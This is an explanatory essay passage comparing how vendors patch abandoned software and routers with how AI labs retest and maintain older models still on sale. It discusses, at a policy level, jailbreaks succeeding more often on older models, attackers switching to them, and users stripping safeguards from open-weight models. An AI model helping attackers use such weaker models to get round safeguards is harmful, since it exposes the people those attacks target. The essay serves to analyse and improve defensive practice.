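Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch in any week while the flaw was secret and a 5% chance once it was public, disclosure would cut the median wait from about 34 weeks to about 14.

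Disclosure also tells attackers about the flaw, so customers are in more danger until the patch arrives. If the vendor has abandoned the product, the patch may never come. Researchers who find a flaw in such a product have to decide whether a public warning will persuade enough owners to replace it.

Customers can remain exposed even after a vendor releases a fix. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread between computers through a flaw in Windows, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers it recorded ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, although many people blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Microsoft had released a patch for Windows 7 on March 14, 59 days before the outbreak.

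Britain's National Audit Office similarly found that most of the infected National Health Service (NHS) devices ran Windows 7 without the patch, although NHS Digital had told hospitals in March and April to install it.

WannaCry is poor evidence that attackers prefer abandoned systems, because it spread automatically to any vulnerable computer it could reach. Windows 7 was far more common than XP, and the XP machines it reached often crashed before it could encrypt them. Microsoft still made a commercial choice about XP. It had a fix for customers who paid for special support, and released it to everyone else only after the outbreak had begun.

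Old network equipment supports the claim better. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were taking over home routers too old to receive updates and selling access to them, so that buyers could hide where their own attacks came from. The router's owner may notice nothing, and most of the harm falls on whoever the buyers attack, so neither the owner nor the manufacturer has much financial reason to act. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to find and replace unsupported devices at the edge of their networks.

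CISA also keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. The catalogue includes flaws in both current and abandoned products. It doesn't record how many devices attackers broke into through each flaw, so it can't show whether abandoned products receive more than their share of attacks.

### Old models still on sale

AI labs keep older models running partly because customers want them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. It removed the model again in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but left it available to developers at that point. In September 2026, Anthropic was still using Opus 4.8 to answer some requests that Fable 5.1's filters had blocked.

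Developers have good reason to stay with an old model, because a new one may answer differently and break a product that worked. Labs therefore offer dated versions that developers can keep using after a newer one comes out. A lab that changed such a version to make it safer would be breaking a promise to its customers. Phone carriers that insist on testing an update before releasing it are similarly trying to avoid changes that break something that worked.

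Labs run new attacks on older models, at least when they launch a replacement. Anthropic's browser test in July 2026 covered both Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5, and OpenAI ran its newer cyber jailbreak tests on both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In both cases the older model did much worse. But these were recent models that the labs needed for comparison, and the labs don't appear to publish a schedule for retesting everything they still sell.

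A lab might reasonably give little testing time to a model that few people use, unless attackers seek that model out. Suppose an old model handles 2% of requests, and a new jailbreak works on it 60% of the time but only 5% of the time on the current model. If 1,000 attempts were divided like ordinary traffic, 20 would go to the old model and 12 of those would succeed. The other 980 would go to the current model and 49 would succeed, so the lab would do better to work on the current model first. If the attackers all chose the old model, 600 attempts would succeed.

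An attacker can switch to an older AI model, as some of the actors in the 2026 threat reports did, whereas a thief can't make someone carry an older phone. If both the old and new models can do a task, an attacker can use either. The old model matters less for tasks that only the new one can do, which is a sensible reason for a lab to put its strictest biology filters on its strongest models.

New safeguards that work from outside a model can protect old models too. Auto mode, for example, stopped nearly all the browser attacks on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic didn't have to retrain the model. Labs decide separately whether to offer the same protection to every customer.

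### Where a model differs from a phone

A lab that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI withdrew it within days without users having to install anything, which no Android manufacturer could have done. A lab that leaves a known weakness in a hosted model for months therefore has fewer excuses than a phone maker with 20,000 variations to test.

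Flaws in a model are harder to fix than flaws in phones or other software, because a lab can't precisely patch what the model refuses. This is one reason companies leave ordinary jailbreaks out of their bug bounties. Retraining a model to block a jailbreak can also make it refuse harmless questions, so the lab has to rerun its other tests to see what else has changed.

The missing patch also makes neglect harder to measure. Each Android flaw has a public identifier, and each update carries a date that shows which bulletins it covers, so Acar and colleagues could match thousands of flaws to particular phones. AI has no equivalent list showing which models each jailbreak works on and when the lab fixed it. A lab could publish something close to such a list without revealing the attacks. For each model on sale, it could give the date of the latest safety test, the kinds of attack the test covered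 and the date the lab will retire the model.

Even that wouldn't help with open-weight models, which had already shown weaker safeguards in the British tests. A developer can release a safer version but can't recall copies of the old one or make people who downloaded it switch. Most will probably move to a better model anyway, but someone who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to.

Phones wear out, and their unpatched flaws mostly go out of use with them. The European Commission expects its rules to lengthen the average life of a mid-range smartphone from 3.0 years to 4.1. A downloaded model will work for as long as somebody has a computer that can run it, so its developer has to find the serious problems before releasing the weights, and has to test it on the assumption that some users will remove its safeguards.
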